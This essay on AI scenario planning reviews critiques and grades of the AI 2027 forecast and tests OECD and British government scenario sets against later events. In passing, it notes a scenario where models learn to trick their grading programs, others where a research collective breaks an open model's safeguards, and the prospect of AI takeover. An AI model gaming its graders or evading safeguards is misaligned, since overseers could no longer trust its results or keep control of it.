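Concrete stories can also test policies. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, from the AI Futures Project (the group behind *AI 2027*), argues that many proposals fail when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they work. While drafting a later scenario, the group had the United States and China agree to pause development, then realised that the technology to verify the pause didn't exist yet. The group went back and added a crash programme to develop the technology. A workshop that recorded only whether the two countries agreed could have missed the problem.

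The group admits that a story doesn't show which parts its writers are confident about, and that writing it in detail can make it seem more likely to them, because people judge events they can easily imagine to be more probable. The group thinks anchoring on one scenario may be the biggest risk, and wants policies that also work in other plausible worlds.

### What the critics objected to

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls the scenario a work of fiction that persuades more through narrative technique than through forecasting. He complains that the story never explains how its later systems come about. Agent-2, for example, improves by training on data that other AI systems generate, but this works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and nobody can check the predicted outcome of a war in the same way. He also objects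 that the scenario does not seriously analyse alternatives or their probabilities. An appendix does forecast when AI will surpass human programmers, but only one of its three forecasts gives even a 50 per cent chance of this by 2027, and he thinks the main story hides this.

Marcus then multiplies the probabilities. If the story needs eight independent developments and each has a 5 per cent chance, the probability of all eight is 0.05⁸, or about 1 in 26 billion. He assumed independence for simplicity, but the result depends on it. A company whose AI systems already speed up its research is much more likely to build the next system on time. If each step had a 50 per cent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the combined probability would be about 0.4 per cent, and at 80 per cent it would be about 17 per cent. Marcus is right that the exact story is improbable, but his figure doesn't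 show that an AI takeover is improbable, since one could happen later or in another way.

Kokotajlo agrees that the story is unlikely to happen exactly as written. He told Sun that the chance was "extremely small", but that he expected broad similarities with what does happen. He also told readers of the AI Futures Project that he and his co-authors had always given probability distributions, and that their medians were later than 2027. His own was 2028, and he recalled Lifland's as 2030 or 2032. This answers the charge that they were certain, but it doesn't fully answer Marcus, because far more people will remember the title than read the distributions.

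The forum critic titotal objected to the models themselves, arguing, in the summary given in Sun's interview, that their errors had created a dangerous illusion of certainty. One of the curves titotal criticised assumes that each doubling of AI's time horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes seven months, all the doublings together can't take more than 7 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 70 months. The curve therefore reaches an infinite horizon in under six years whether AI starts with one-minute or one-hour tasks, so the measured starting point hardly matters. Lifland accepted some of titotal's corrections and revised the model, but still thought accelerating growth was likely enough to include.

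That exchange was possible because the team had published its model, whereas "Take-Off" has no equations for a critic to correct. But a model can also lead readers to trust parts of a story that it doesn't cover, and no calculation in *AI 2027* supports the coups or the elections. The accuracy of its dates is a separate question, which can be checked against events.

Marcus also fears that the story will speed up the race it warns about by helping companies raise money and by alarming hawks in Washington and Beijing. Kokotajlo takes this seriously and expects companies to cite *AI 2027* when they want to cut corners on safety. He thinks they would find another excuse without it, and that the public needs to know where AI is heading.

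He wants to counter the illusion of certainty by publishing more scenarios, so that readers see a branching tree instead of a single path. His team has worked on further branches and held a contest for outsiders, which attracted about 15 entries, mostly of low quality. If most of the branches come from one team, they will probably share many of its assumptions.

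## Checking published AI scenarios against events

Kokotajlo wants scenarios to include dates because dates make writers accountable. Enough of those dates have now passed to check some writers' claims against events. But most government scenario sets contain few dated claims, and it would be unfair to grade them as forecasts.

### What counts as a fair check

A checker can score a forecast on its dates and numbers. If the forecast includes probabilities, the usual penalty is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gave 0.8 to an event gets a penalty of 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. One event reveals little about the forecaster's accuracy, so the checker needs many events and a comparison, such as a simple trend line or what other people expected at the time.

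An exploratory set has no such numbers, so the checker can ask whether events stayed within its range, whether it listed the drivers that turned out to matter, and whether its warning signs appeared early enough for anyone to act. A set that allows for everything can't fail the range test, so it helps to ask what the set ruled out. A set hasn't failed just because one of its scenarios didn't happen, since its writers never expected all of them to.

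Anyone checking a scenario against events should set the grading criteria before looking at the outcomes. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted human-level general AI by 2027. Of eight major predictions, it rates three on track, one clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade), two open and two too early to grade. It also states in advance what evidence would change each verdict.

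### The story from 2021

In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote "What 2026 looks like", a year-by-year story about AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a reader who didn't notice the publication date could mistake it for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the last four years".

This high praise comes from Scott Alexander, who also co-authored *AI 2027*, and it is a judgement of overall resemblance, not a score. Readers who know what happened notice the correct predictions and interpret vague passages generously. A proper check would list the story's claims, have someone who hasn't read it record what happened, and compare the result with what other people expected in 2021. This would be a good time to do it, since the story's last year is only now ending.

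### AI 2027 after 20 months

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) said their goal in *AI 2027* was predictive accuracy, so it is fair to score the scenario against events. Lifland said in an AXRP interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. The scenario's dates roughly followed Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing.

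Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions for 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They estimated how fast each measure was moving relative to the scenario, where 1 means on pace and 0.5 means half as fast.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
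| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top US company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The test score was the worst of these misses. The best model started at 72 per cent and gained 2.5 points, compared with the 13 predicted in the scenario. Overall, they put progress at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Averaging all 15 predictions separately would have given 75 per cent, but seven of them concerned computing power, so they averaged by category instead. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace, including the prediction that AI agents would impress people in demonstrations but be unreliable in practice.

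One grade depends on which version of the forecast is used. The time horizon at 80 per cent reliability was growing 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the team's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve the team had published, which contained an error. The 0.66 grade seems fairer because readers saw the published curve.

If everything continued at 65 per cent of the story's pace, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence, which takes all of 2027 in the story, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their preliminary estimate of the pace to 75 per cent. At that pace, the rise would run from roughly August 2027 to the end of 2028.

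Another prediction, due at the end of December, will almost certainly miss. In a central run of the original model, AI can by then complete three working weeks of software work, or about 120 hours, at 80 per cent reliability. GPT-6 Astra's horizon in September was about 40 hours at 50 per cent reliability. Even if that doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach only about 85 hours by the end of the year, and the horizon at 80 per cent is always shorter.

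Outside checks of *AI 2027* are less detailed. One reader, who reviewed the scenario in November 2025, commented under the grading that they would have put the scenario's pace at 75 to 80 per cent. Another complained that the grading covered the leading company's margin without naming the company.

Comparing *AI 2027* with other forecasts is more informative. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey from that year, although the AI Futures Project helped to write the analysis. The respondents made mistakes similar to those in *AI 2027*. They expected a score of 88 per cent on the software test by the end of 2025, when the best was 81, and they underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by about half. Todd's (2026) *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* scores forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters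 and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months usually took six to 18. Like the company leaders, *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred, but its error looks fairly small, since the actual pace was 65 to 75 per cent of the predicted one.

### Too fast, then too slow

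The authors' own forecasts have moved in both directions. They moved to later dates during 2025, and by February 2026 Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding was 2029, while Lifland's was in the early 2030s. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's earlier by a similar amount. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the forecasts slightly earlier again. By November, Lifland and colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also calculated that, if METR is right about Anthropic, the speedup of AI progress by AI is five months ahead of the scenario.

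凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives more figures from METR's 11-week investigation. A combined score for Anthropic's models rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 afterwards, or 1.9 times as fast. The 95 per cent interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. The 1.7-fold speed-up from AI, calculated as 1 + (0.8 × 0.9), uses the central estimate of 1.9 and attributes 80 per cent of the increase to AI, a share METR calls a guess. If the score had risen only 1.1 times as fast, the speed-up from AI would be 1.08, and the five-month lead would almost certainly disappear.

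The world could be at 75 per cent of the story's pace and also five months ahead of it because the first figure mostly measures results, such as test scores and revenue, while the second concerns one cause of progress, AI speeding up research, at one company. If the speed-up is as large as METR guessed, the results should start to catch up with the story during 2027. If they don't, METR's guess was probably too high.

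### The lowest British capability level

The scenario sets from the British government, the OECD and the Centre for Future Generations are exploratory, so the main question is whether their range includes what happens. Events have cast the most doubt on the low end of that range.

At the lowest capability level in GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026), AI in 2030 supports scientific discoveries but "cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs". On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major open question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, considers the proof's construction completely new. In the LessWrong analysis *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder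 counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results.

People still chose many of the problems and checked the answers, so the word "autonomously" is open to dispute. But finding a new construction that specialists had missed for years is a breakthrough on any ordinary reading, and AI is unlikely to lose the ability by 2030. In mathematics, at least, that part of the definition has already happened. "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" both use this capability level.

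Other parts of the definition are still open. The lowest level also describes AI that struggles with long, open-ended tasks, isn't fully reliable and can't keep learning after release. METR's November tests support the first two points, since none of the AI evaluations that the models designed was good enough to use. Proofs also suit AI unusually well because a computer can check them, whereas a new drug still has to be tested in a laboratory and on patients.

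Adoption and jobs are even less settled. GO-Science reports that only about one in four British firms used AI in 2026, and that fewer than a third of employees in those firms did. It found that hiring slowed more for entry-level jobs and jobs more exposed to AI, but found little firm evidence that AI was the cause. In "Slow Burn", legal worries and public opposition limit how much AI people use and how much freedom they give it, whether or not AI can prove theorems.

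This exposes a gap in the set. GO-Science acknowledges that very capable AI could coexist with low adoption, but none of its scenarios shows this. Both scenarios with a capability score of 1 have adoption scores of 3 or less, and the other three have adoption scores of 4 or 5. If capability keeps rising while most firms hesitate to adopt AI, departments will have no scenario for it. "Augmented Growth" does at least cover a future with capable AI and few job losses.

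### The OECD's curves in their first year

Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025. In their "Progress Stalls" scenario, the best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025 and can manage some university-level mathematics. For software tasks, they doubled the time horizon from the 137 minutes of the time to 274 minutes, which they listed as four hours, and held it there until 2030. The best model had already reached about five hours in January 2026, a month before the OECD published the paper, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 in February.

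The other three classes also have rules for extending the trend. The September figures below come from applying those rules for 13 months from GPT-5's release in August 2025.

| Class | How the seven-month doubling time changes | September 2026 | Mid-2030, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Growth stops after one doubling | About 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | About 7 hours | 2 days |
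| Progress Continues | No change | About 8 hours | 24 days |
| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling is 10% faster than the last | About 9 hours | More than a month |

GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours are far above all four curves. The figure is uncertain, but even half of it would be more than double the highest curve. The classes differ widely by 2030 but are only about four hours apart in the first year, because every curve starts from the same seven-month doubling time. A team that wants a wide range should check that the range is also wide in the near term.

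A day in the published figures also means about 24 hours of work, not a working day. Hobbs and colleagues double a 741-minute horizon for scientific questions to get 24.7 hours, which they list as one day. Two days of software work therefore means at least 48 hours, which is more than a working week. GPT-6 Astra is already close to the "Progress Slows" figure, nearly four years early.

None of this shows that the world is in "Progress Accelerates", because one measure of software work doesn't cover robots or social skills. "Progress Stalls" also includes made-up facts, poor memory and clumsy robots, and some of these weaknesses could last until 2030.

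Hobbs and colleagues did better on drivers. They expected the fastest progress where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics, and they listed the use of AI to develop AI as a key uncertainty. They offered no formal warning signs, but anyone tracking the four-hour figure would have seen by February that "Progress Stalls" was becoming unlikely.

### The data wall in "Plateau"

Özcan and colleagues included dates in their "Plateau" scenario, which makes it easier to check. In the scenario, developers run out of high-quality data, synthetic data proves costly and ineffective, and investors lose interest. By late 2026 progress "has further plateaued", and the shortages of data and money prevent companies from training ever-larger models.

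That didn't happen on schedule. METR found progress at Anthropic speeding up from October 2025, and software horizons grew faster in 2026 than their long-run trend. Money wasn't obviously short either. Hobbs and colleagues cite a forecast that the five highest-spending American companies would invest $736 billion over 2025 and 2026. They also thought developers could probably keep expanding their datasets until 2030, partly with video and synthetic data, so the data wall was already in doubt.

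Some details have held up better. In "Plateau", AI is strong at coding and mathematics, software teams routinely use coding agents, and models learn to trick the programs that grade them. The story's claim that training with these grading programs doesn't carry over well to other kinds of work is still plausible, and a reader could accept it while rejecting the data wall.

The two endings have also held up differently. "A bright winter" depends on a huge training run in 2027 disappointing everyone. In "Decentralised mayhem", that run succeeds, and another company openly releases a similar model, whose safeguards a research collective then breaks. A cybersecurity agency could still use the second ending, because that ending doesn't depend on the slow years that come before it.

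### When a slow scenario stops being useful

Supporters of these scenarios can reply that nobody claimed they would come true. A slow scenario tests whether a policy depends on rapid progress, and a government that plans only for take-off could waste a lot of money. Hobbs and colleagues also point out that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau.

This is a good defence of slow progress in general, but not of a plateau at 2025 capabilities. A department learns very little if its cyber defences pass a test against AI that can only handle four-hour jobs. It should restart the slow scenario from what AI can do now and check whether the scenario's conclusions still hold.

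In the slow world, the government unit scored waiting 8 and overseeing developers 5. In the other three worlds, waiting scored 4, 1 and 5, against 4, 8 and 6 for oversight, so the slow world was the only reason to keep that option. If the unit restarted the slow world from the AI systems of December 2026, which can already do serious harm without further progress, it might give waiting 5 and oversight 6. Waiting would then never beat oversight, and the unit could drop it without estimating any probabilities.

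A scenario with a slow AI transition is no longer a useful test of a policy option if the option does well only because the scenario assumes a limit that AI has already passed. The scenario is still worth using if the result depends instead on slow adoption or unreliable systems.

### What revision costs

An intuitive logics set takes a lot of work to revise because each story is a chain of causes. If one link fails, the writers may have to replace everything after it, and they need a new workshop to agree on what comes next. The 2026 revision of the British set, which combines workshops with morphological analysis, gives some idea of the work. GO-Science held workshops with 13 government bodies, consulted 16 outside experts and rewrote every scenario and all the supporting evidence. The lowest capability level was out of date in mathematics less than four months after publication.

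La Prospective lets a team revise part of its work. If the unit changed its mind about automation, it would need to reconsider six of the 12 scores in its influence matrix. Adding adoption as a fifth driver would require eight new scores, while adding a variable to a study with 70 would require 140. Removing an outdated value from a morphological analysis takes minutes if the team still has its rules. Updating the actor analysis takes longer because companies and states change their aims without announcing it. A new round of SMIC requires surveying the experts again.

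A trend takes the least work to update. The unit needed only one line of arithmetic to restart its own trend from 40 hours. But the measure behind a trend can stop being useful, and replacing it takes longer. In their August update, Lifland and colleagues explain that nobody knows what time horizon would amount to fully automated coding, or whether any would. They therefore added two other measures, company revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers. For the second, they track the gain above normal speed, so a rise from 1.5 times to twice normal speed counts as one doubling, because the gain goes from 0.5 to 1. The update came out late, partly because changing the model and documenting the changes took time.

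Updates that take little effort can also come too often. A ministry that rebuilt its plans after every new forecast from the *AI 2027* team would have done so three times in 2026. *AI 2027* itself has kept its original dates, although in November 2025 the team added a note about its later medians.

A team can make revision easier by keeping the parts that go out of date fastest separate from the stories. GO-Science put its three capability paths in an annex that departments can use separately, so it could replace the lowest path without completely rewriting "Slow Burn". The unit could do the same, and decide now to reopen its scenarios whenever AI passes a limit that one of them depends on.
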